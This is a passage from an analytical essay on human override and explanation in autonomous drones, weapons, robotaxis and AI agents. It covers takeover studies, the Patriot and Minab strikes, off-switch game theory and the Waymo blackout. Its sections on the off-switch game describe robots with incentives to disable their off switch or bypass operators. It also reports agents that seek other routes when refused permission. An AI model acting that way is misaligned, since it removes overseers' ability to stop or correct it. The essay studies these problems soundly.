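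If people do wait for a threshold, training them to press the button faster won't help with faults that never look alarming, such as when glare causes a drone to descend smoothly. A drone shaking in the wind, by contrast, gives the operator an obvious reason to act.

### Telling the operator why

When the drone detects the problem itself and asks for help, it can give its reason with the request, which should shorten the time a person needs to understand the problem. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with 400 people, most of whom probably had little or no experience of flying drones. Each person watched ten simulated flights that ended in trouble, such as strong wind near a mountain. The request lasted ten seconds, and the person then had up to seven seconds to choose one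 of six responses, such as going down or landing under shelter.

People who heard only beeps chose correctly 48.7% of the time. Highlighting the relevant icons on the screen, such as wind speed and altitude, raised this to 51.3%, and adding a spoken reason raised it to 57.3%. For example, an operator who sees a mountain ahead may want to climb over it, but hearing that the wind is stronger higher up can help them choose the right response, which is to descend.

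Shortening the spoken reason from a full sentence to "Strong wind! High altitude!" saved about a second of speech but did not make people faster or more accurate. When the icons lit up only as the voice mentioned them, people responded more slowly. The information also led people towards wrong answers in 5 of the 20 scenarios. Gundappa and colleagues made the scenarios difficult on purpose and warn against reading much into the size of the improvement. Even with the best explanation and 17 seconds in total, people chose wrongly more than 40% of the time. They ran out of time before answering in only about 3% of the trials, so most of the errors came from poor judgement or missing knowledge.

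Driving studies that Gundappa and colleagues review support giving the explanation before the request to take over. In one, drivers took longer to grab the wheel when the explanation and the request arrived together. In another, drivers generally preferred a system that explained the problem 30 seconds ahead and asked them to take over 15 seconds ahead. Gundappa and colleagues therefore finished the spoken explanation before the seven seconds began, but they didn't test a version in which the two overlapped, so their results can't show how much the early start helped.

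### People who could have stopped it

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which use radar and missiles to defend against aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

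A minute is several times longer than any takeover time in the driving studies, and the crew had the authority to hold fire and could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. But they believed a missile was coming straight at them and had little to check that belief against. Much of their communications equipment had not arrived, which limited their view of the other air traffic. The board also found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and reacting quickly, and had covered little about identifying false alarms. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said that operators had learned to trust its software.

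Much less information is public about the 2026 war in Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On 28 February, a strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

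By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that the investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding the findings. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections.

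Public information about the causes therefore comes from the press. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the investigation blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground, and some analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software caused the error, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

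A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer to consider each target, because many can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before. If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. But even an hour isn't much use to someone who spends it looking at a database entry that wrongly lists a school as a military site. If the officials' account is right, somebody needed the time to look at recent images of the site and the authority to remove it from the list. The speed of the campaign would have made that check harder, though the published accounts don't show how long anyone spent on this target.

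### When approval becomes routine

The Patriot crew faced a rare emergency, but people who supervise AI agents face frequent, routine decisions. Many of these agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands, ask for permission before each risky step. Almost every request is harmless, so after a while people stop reading them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went through under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These are reports of problems, so they can't show how often approval works.

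The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they too became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. According to the study, repeated approval may therefore reflect only habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task when refused permission. A refusal may block one command without stopping what the person objected to, much as a swarm can send a second drone when an operator halts the first.

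*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people approve actions they should refuse. When the agent asked for permission each time, participants approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task, about 40%. The agent waited for their answers, so slow reactions can't explain the result. An operator who gets one bad request in a thousand over months of work might do worse than these participants, who saw many in a short experiment.

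Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it, as well as their attention, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's argument about process plants to software agents. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing or programming, so it is uncertain how quickly a professional supervisor would lose these skills.

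### Making the override usable

Overrides can still be useful. Designers have several ways to give people more time or make the decision easier, but the evidence for these methods varies widely in quality.

The most reliable way to give a person time to use the override is to slow the system down. At 5 metres per second, the drone in the invented example would stop in 30 metres instead of 105, with the same operator, radio link and brakes. This follows from the arithmetic and needs no change in human behaviour, but the drone would search only a third as much river per minute. Slowing down doesn't help if the operator never notices the fault, and some systems, such as missile defences, have to act quickly.

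Limits set in advance, such as a minimum altitude, can act before a person could, but people have to choose good ones. In the experiment on AI agents, 16 of the first 94 participants wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do. These rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking for approval each time, though with so few people writing rules, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. A minimum altitude is also much easier to specify than everything an agent may do with somebody's files. Preset limits seem best suited to dangers that people can describe exactly, with live approval for the rest.

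Early warning has the most experimental support. Drivers do better with more time, up to a point, and in the few studies that tested it, drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second faster. Liang and colleagues caution that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. More fundamentally, a system can only warn about problems it detects. A drone can warn about a falling battery half a minute ahead, but not about glare that it has misclassified as mist with high confidence.

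Practice also makes people faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In the drone example, that would mean the drone travels 15 metres less before the person takes over. The drivers may have been faster partly because they expected another request, and a second attempt soon after the first doesn't show what people remember six months later. Practice should also include cases in which the right response is to wait or to doubt the system, which the Patriot crew's training had largely left out.

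Supervisors can also plant faults to test whether operators are still paying attention, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The evidence for drones is indirect. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) varied human inputs to a system of several drones in a series of tests that ended with real flights. Each level of testing exposed failures in the interaction between people and drones, including some the researchers hadn't known about. This is good evidence that planted errors reveal weak designs, but not that they keep operators alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend related measures, including deliberate pauses, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating people between tasks. They draw these from earlier research and haven't tested them together.

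Planted faults would at least show whether an operator notices problems before approving an action. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose rejecting a company's claim that people approve its agent's actions if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. This is hard to judge from logs alone, because a fast approval may come from an expert who saw at once that the request was fine. If the same expert also approves 12 of 20 planted requests that should have been refused, the approvals are not a reliable check. For drones, most of these tests should be run in a simulator, because an operator who expects planted faults during real flights might mistake a genuine emergency for a test.

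## When an explanation or an override is worth its cost

Supervising a drone takes a person's attention, and even a good operator will sometimes halt a flight that was going well. The third premise of the case for human control is that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, which is partly a question of arithmetic. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a way to calculate how much better a mission turns out on average when a person can intervene.

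### The value of a perfect override

Suppose the drone over the river is about to descend because its classifier reports mist. Let U be the value, in points, of descending rather than halting. If there is mist, U is +10, because the camera can pick out a person from lower down. If the classifier has misclassified glare as mist, U is −60, because the drone will run out of battery before it reaches the missing person. Halting is worth 0 by definition, so U must include any harm halting would do. E[U] is the average of U, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

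With nobody to stop it, the drone should descend if E[U] is positive and halt otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Now add an operator who always knows whether U is positive and halts the drone only when it isn't. Each descent is then worth max(U, 0), so the average is E[max(U, 0)]. The value of a faultless, free override is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the chance of mist is 0.9, E[U] is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so an unsupervised drone should descend. A perfect operator keeps the average gain of 9 points from real mist and avoids the average loss of 6 points from glare, so the override is worth 6 points.

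The formula comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which uses a simple game to study whether a robot would have a reason to disable its own off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to bypass the person, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, however, the robot's goal is to maximise value for the person, who knows U but can't fully describe it to the robot.

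A rational person presses the switch only when the action would make things worse, so being stopped raises the quantity the robot is trying to maximise. A lightning strike that disabled the robot at random would have no such connection with that quantity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot's estimate allows for both good and bad outcomes, even if a good one is far more likely.

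### An operator who makes mistakes

The proof fails if the person can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the general problem to five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

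For the drone, let d be the probability that the operator stops a bad descent, f the probability that the operator stops a good one, and c the cost of supervision. The average result is

0.9 × 10 × (1 − f) − 0.1 × 60 × (1 − d) − c = 3 + 6d − 9f − c

An unsupervised drone is worth 3, so the operator adds 6d − 9f − c. The table applies this formula to four invented cases, and its cost column includes the cost of any explanation.

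| Supervision | d | f | Cost | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and free | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary operator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Same operator, useful explanation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Same operator, persuasive explanation | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The ordinary operator achieves less than a fifth of what a perfect one would. With the same f and c, an operator who caught fewer than about 32% of the bad descents would be worse than no operator. Although a needless halt loses 10 points and a missed error loses 60, f has the larger multiplier because good descents are nine times as common as bad ones.

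The useful explanation raises d from 0.5 to 0.7, for a net gain of 0.4 after subtracting 0.8 for reading time and delay. The persuasive explanation makes the operator more likely to accept any descent. This prevents some needless halts but lets through more bad descents, so the operator does slightly more harm than good.

Supervision can also make a task worth attempting. If the chance of glare were 0.2, E[U] would be −4 without supervision, so the drone shouldn't descend. With the ordinary operator, the descent would be worth 0.2 on average, barely better than halting.

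Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model human error by having the person allow an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. This assumes that people rarely get important decisions wrong. With β = 10, the operator would halt 27% of the good descents but miss only about one bad descent in 400. No value of β reproduces the ordinary operator in the table, who misses half of the bad descents, because under this formula only someone choosing at random would miss that many. The assumption is reasonable when a bigger danger is easier to see, but it fits glare poorly, because glare can make a disastrous descent look exactly like a correct one.

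### A system that is wrongly certain

The robot in the game waits because its estimate allows for a bad outcome. Suppose the drone's software puts the probability of mist at 100%. By its calculation, U is always +10 and an operator can only do harm, by halting good descents and taking up time. With f = 0.1 and c = 1, supervision appears to lose 2 points. A drone designed to maximise its own estimate of U would then bypass the operator, even when there was glare and it most needed stopping.

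Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with them. Carey argues that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors and should accept correction despite them. *New paper*, a summary by MIRI, the research institute that published the work, quotes a preference for designs that depend on one small verified module rather than on the system's whole set of probabilities being right. The separate gate that Borghoff and colleagues put between the steering program and the autopilot follows the same principle.

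Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it more likely to wait but reduces the value it produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person isn't fully rational.

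Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving a system five goals in strict order, with deference to people first, keeping the off switch accessible second and the task last. Success at the task can then never outweigh an order to stop. The paper proves a limit on the probability of violating the safety goals even if the system has learned each goal imperfectly, though the limit depends on the size of the learning errors. Such a system would also obey mistaken halts, so its users would bear the full loss from f.

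Freedman and Gleave describe a further difficulty with repeated decisions in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot infers that this action was bad, but it expects to do more good by staying on and proposing the other one. Adding a "wait" command solves this version of the problem, because the person can then reject an action without shutting the robot down, and a shutdown order means that nothing else is worth trying. This is a reason to give a drone a pause command as well as one that ends the flight.

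### What an explanation adds to an override

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a software assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

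| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but doesn't reveal which code it has, the user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and both want the same result, it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without asking.

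If the assistant explains which code it has before asking, the user can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed never loses by deferring to a rational user. But when it can give only partial explanations, a larger though still limited set of messages makes it defer less often in some games under the best joint strategy. Better communication never lowers the best achievable result, but that result may involve less human control.

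### Deciding when to explain

Whether an explanation is worth giving depends on the situation. The useful explanation in the drone example raises d by 0.2, so it prevents an average loss of 1.2 points when one descent in ten is bad. If only one in fifty were bad, it would prevent an average loss of 0.24 points, less than the 0.8 points lost by giving it. The explanation is worth giving only if the chance of a bad descent is more than one in 15.

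*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal method for this choice. It covers self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or configuration as conditions change, under an operator who can intervene in questionable decisions. The method describes an explanation by its content, effect and cost. For the drone, the content might be the mist label and a camera image, the effect would be the change in d and f, and the cost would include the delay while the operator reads. The method also counts the possibility that the operator will judge badly.

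Their method uses probabilistic model checking, which Gross and Spieker also used to test language models' explanations. Here the formal model covers both the operator and the system, and the software calculates whether giving an explanation improves the expected outcome. This kind of model can include details that 6d − 9f − c leaves out, such as a battery that drains while the operator reads.

*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) considers operators who carry out part of the response themselves, such as physical changes that software can't make. An explanation is valuable if it helps the operator do that work well. In the paper's example, a news website faces a possible denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic. If an explanation delays the response too long, the harm to the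 site may outweigh the benefit of a better-informed operator. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (2021) extends the approach to advance notice of a task, and accounts for operators who ignore the notice or have different levels of training.

These methods find the best choice for the modeled operator, who may not resemble the real one. If an engineer assumes that explanations raise d when they make people accept more errors, the software will recommend harmful explanations. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, point out that the effect depends on factors such as people's expertise and the explanation's format. They argue that always showing the same type of explanation is a mistake, but that rules of thumb for adapting it are hard to rely on.

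### Explaining a surprising plan or avoiding it

A drone can also save the operator from reading an explanation by doing what the operator expects, though this may make the flight longer or riskier. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a planner called MEGA that weighs the two costs. It builds on model reconciliation, in which the robot corrects the person's picture of the task until its plan makes sense. MEGA chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E that minimise

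|E| + α × (C(π) − C\*)

Here |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the cost of the plan to the robot, and C\* is the cost of the robot's lowest-cost plan. After the corrections, π must also be the best plan according to the person's understanding of the task. The designer chooses α, the number of corrections considered as bad as one extra unit of plan cost. If α is 0, the robot gives the shortest explanation it can, whatever the plan costs, while a large α makes it use its lowest-cost plan and explain whatever is necessary.

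In their demonstration, a robot has to photograph a location in a damaged building, and its commander expects it to take a corridor that rubble has blocked. The robot can clear rubble from another passage, which is slow but requires only one correction to the commander's map, or go through a gap left by a collapsed wall, which is faster but requires three.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tested the trade-off with 27 people, who judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. On average, the robot's lowest-cost plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, the compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and the plans people already expected had a cost of 16 and needed none. If those averages described a single mission, MEGA would choose the expected plan for α below about 0.13, the compromise for α up to 0.5, and the lowest-cost plan above that.

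The compromise plans needed shorter explanations, but people asked for one about as often as they did with the cheapest plans, because both looked wrong on their maps. They also asked about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their map. Some of those requests were probably sensible, since people can't compare every route in their heads. A request took 5 points off their score, while a right answer earned 50 and a wrong one lost 20, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. MEGA's formula counts corrections but not the effort of checking a plan, which Chakraborti and colleagues say it should include.

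The calculation can also be slow. In one test problem, MEGA took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two ways and about 93 minutes when they differed in ten. A drone in flight would need an approximation or an answer prepared in advance.

### Deciding who should be in control

A takeover raises a similar trade-off, because changing control has downsides even if the person then steers better. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model this in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* with a method called Flip-Team. Their total cost includes how well the vehicle performs under each controller, a cost *h* when the human acts to change control, and a cost *a* when the software does. These switching costs represent burdens such as mental effort and the risk of a bad transition.

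Let Δ be the expected future saving from having the human in control instead of the software. An attempt by the human to take over alone costs h and succeeds with probability p, so it is worth making when pΔ > h. A handover that the software also requests always succeeds but costs h + a. Taking over alone is the best option when Δ lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), and that range exists only if p is at least h/(h + a). Once the human is in control, the software gets control back only if both agree.

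Banik and Hovakimyan interpret p as the human's tendency to use the override. If p is below the threshold, they suggest alerting the operator or making takeovers easier instead of relying on them to step in. They tested the policy on a simulated drone descending to a target altitude, with h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.6. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

| Policy | Total cost | Changes of control | Time under human control |
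|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team cost 6% less than constant human control and 11% less than constant autonomy. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match these figures. The most useful result may be that the last policy, the obvious rule of calling the human when things go wrong, did worse than never changing control. This was because it didn't account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human wouldn't respond.

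The simulated human was another control program, one that corrected errors faster at a higher cost. Its value of p was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end, a fixed timetable that Flip-Team had in advance. The descent lasted three seconds, only slightly longer than drivers in the takeover studies took on average to respond, so a real operator could hardly have taken control and handed it back in that time.

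The timetable also leaves out most of what determines whether an operator intervenes. In the simulation, p didn't rise when the drone was in trouble, fall when the operator was busy with another drone, or change after an explanation. The human also never took over by mistake, because in the model the human can attempt a takeover only when the policy recommends it. In the earlier formula, p roughly corresponds to d, and f is zero. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that they still have to test the method with real people.

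### Measuring d, f and c

Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from how often an operator overrides the software while the software is in control. That frequency doesn't distinguish good interventions from bad ones. If 10 of 100 flights are bad and an operator halts 14, the operator might have stopped all 10 bad flights and 4 good ones, or 1 bad flight and 13 good ones. With the payoffs from the drone example, and before counting c, the operator adds 5.6 points per flight in the first case and loses 0.7 in the second.

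Experiments often provide only some of the formula's inputs. In the experiment on AI agents' permission requests, for example, d was about 0.6. With that value of d, the drone's payoffs and c = 1, supervision would be worthwhile only if people refused fewer than 29% of the legitimate requests.

*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) reports one of the few direct measurements of how much an explanation helps people judge a plan. Ninety-nine people received a set of priorities, such as caring more about safety than speed, and judged whether a robot's route was the best one for them. The robot sometimes had different priorities. For 49 of them, the robot also described an alternative route and explained why it had rejected it, for example because saving a minute wasn't worth a higher risk of collision. These people were 3.8 times more likely to judge correctly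 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). People without the explanation tended to agree with the robot.

The figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is presumably an odds ratio. If so, an operator who caught half of the bad plans without the explanation would catch about 79% with it, or 67% at the low end of the interval. Either improvement would outweigh the cost of 0.8 in the drone example. The result is more encouraging than the one for cyberattack alerts, perhaps because these people knew their own priorities and the robot may not have. But the study gives one figure for good and bad plans together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a higher d and how much from a lower f.

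Rare failures are the hardest to measure. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad and loses 6,000 points, while a good action still gains 10. An operator then adds about 6d − 10f − c, almost the same as before. Estimating d to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 bad actions, which would take about 100,000 actions to occur in normal operation. Planting faults in a simulator is much quicker, but the estimate is reliable only if operators behave there as they would in a real flight.

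The remaining quantity, the cost c, includes the operator's wages and reading time. It also includes any error the operator misses on the other three drones, which fly unwatched while the operator reads one drone's explanation.

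## What explanation and override cost in operation

The operator's time is the easiest cost of supervision to estimate. The longer an operator spends on each drone, the fewer drones they can supervise, so providing explanations requires more staff for the same number of drones.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who study human-robot teams estimate the number of vehicles per operator with a formula called fan-out:

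fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

NT is the time a vehicle can be left alone, IT is the time each interaction takes, and WT is the time the vehicle waits for attention. Suppose each drone over the river can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. While one drone flies alone, the operator can attend to six others, so one person can supervise seven if no drone has to wait. If the operator also spends ten seconds reading an explanation at every interaction, the number falls to 120/30 + 1, or 5. A team with 35 drones in the air would then need seven operators instead of five.

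The operator may not need an explanation every time. If they ask for one at every fifth interaction, the average interaction takes 22 seconds and one person can still manage six drones. An explanation can also restore fan-out to 7, despite the longer interactions, if it leads the operator to correct a setting and the drone can then fly alone for 180 seconds.

The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike, that they need help independently of one another, and that the operator deals with one at a time and has no other work. Its use of averages also hides how tight the schedule is. If seven drones each need 20 seconds of the operator's time in every 140, the operator is busy the whole time, and the next drone has to wait whenever an interaction runs long. With five drones and no explanations, the operator is busy 71% of the time and can absorb some delays.

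Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, give three reasons a drone may wait: the operator is working out what it is doing, is finishing with another drone, or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Including these waits in predictions for a simulated group of drones reduced the number of drones one person could handle by up to 67%, mostly because of problems the operator hadn't noticed. Even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, unnoticed problems cut the number by 36%. For the seven drones in the example, a 67% reduction would leave about two and a 36% reduction about four.

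An explanation can save time as well as use it, since a short message about the drone's situation might spare the operator several seconds of working it out. The formula can't predict which effect will be larger.

Two programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to get around the limit by having people command groups. In tests of its CODE programme in 2018, a mission commander gave objectives to as many as six real and 24 simulated aircraft, which divided the work among themselves while communications and satellite navigation were unreliable or unavailable. The OFFSET programme aimed at swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for small infantry units. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one team's commander in the last OFFSET field exercise and concluded that a single person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots. The commander completed the missions, but their estimated workload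 often crossed the overload threshold.

The commander was focused on the group's task, and a robot that misread its surroundings could easily have gone unnoticed. The results therefore don't mean that one person can check why each of 100 robots acts as it does.

### Ratios in civil practice

Regulators often limit how many vehicles one person may control before anyone calculates how many that person could handle. The basic US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, allows a remote pilot only one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration waives the limit. A delivery company that wants one pilot to supervise many drones therefore needs specific permission, even if the drones are easy to supervise.

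The number of robotaxis per remote operator varies widely. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but they have since relaxed the rule. Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. At the old Chinese ratio, the same fleet would need 1,000 people on duty at once.

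The two ratios describe different jobs, since Waymo's agents answer questions and don't watch the cars. Seven US companies answered questions about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but all seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate NT or tell whether a ratio leaves any spare staff for a day when the cars need more help than usual.

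### The San Francisco power cut

During a blackout on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more confirmation requests than its staff could answer. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars handled the early stages of the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. By evening the cars were encountering more dark junctions and sending more requests, and the system became overloaded.

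A fan-out calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each answer takes 30 seconds and each car manages alone for 21 minutes between requests, one agent can serve 43 cars without a queue. If failed traffic lights cut that interval to five minutes, the same agent can serve only 11. A thousand such cars would need 91 agents, more than Waymo has on shift worldwide, even if no other cars needed help. The request times and the number of cars are invented, but in the real blackout the cars did all need help at the same time and for the same reason.

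City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Some may involve the same car. A supervisor at the hearing pointed to video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo's representative had earlier told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

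The queue also delayed people trying to reach the company. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, the city's emergency management director said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A police officer or firefighter standing beside a stalled car could see what was wrong but had no quick way to get the car moved.

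Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That seems fair about the staffing, but the design contributed too. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was still adapting them to the size of its fleet. Checks that cause almost no delay with 50 cars can block traffic across a city when there are 1,000. During the blackout, the company had to pause its service, tell the cars to pull over and bring them back to the depots in waves.

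Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Even if the staff answered every question correctly, they could have released the cars in the wrong order.

### Needless halts

Most of those cars were in no danger. They stopped because their software was uncertain or was waiting for a person to confirm its decision, and the stops caused the harm. A drone hovering over open water inconveniences nobody, but it loses time for its mission. Suppose a search drone with 25 minutes of battery halts six times, for 45 seconds each, while the operator checks reports of mist. It loses 4.5 minutes, or 18% of the flight. At a search speed of 5 metres per second, this leaves 1,350 metres of river unsearched.

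In Ukraine, soldiers sometimes halt their own side's drones by accident. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a team that flew first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes infantry who switched on a portable jammer whenever they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. About 3% of his team's sorties failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning. The infantry had good reason not to check, since the delay could kill them if the drone was hostile. An operator with a stop button faces a milder version of the same choice, and will also press it too often if a missed danger is much worse than a lost flight.

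### Radio, computing and weight

A halt command takes up a few dozen bytes and a written explanation perhaps 200. The video that lets the operator check the explanation needs far more radio capacity. At a modest 2 megabits per second, one second of video uses as much as 1,250 such explanations. Four drones would need 8 megabits per second and twenty would need 40. Sending one still image with each explanation instead would use far less capacity, but the operator would see only the moment that the software selected.

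Jajcay reports that near the front in Ukraine, as many as a dozen drone teams might compete for a handful of radio frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one to become free. When two drones ended up on the same frequency, both usually crashed.

Video can also help the enemy. Anyone with a portable receiver could tune in to the older analogue signals, watch the drone's video and work out where it was heading, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. Newer digital links that hop between frequencies are much harder to intercept.

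Delay is a smaller problem on civil roads. The companies that answered Markey's office reported average one-way delays of about 80 to 300 milliseconds. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which matters a great deal when staff are steering it remotely but very little when they are answering a question about a parked van. Several companies said their cars are often designed to pull over or otherwise reach a low-risk state if they can't contact remote staff in time, so a poor connection can also cause a needless stop.

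Explanations add little to the work of the drone's computer, and the computer has become cheap. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) describes guidance that runs on a board costing about $100. Weight matters more on a small aircraft. A 150-gram module would use up a tenth of the 1.5 kilograms that one of Jajcay's drones could carry. A radio adds weight and drains the battery, so a designer who removes the operator's link saves some weight and power.

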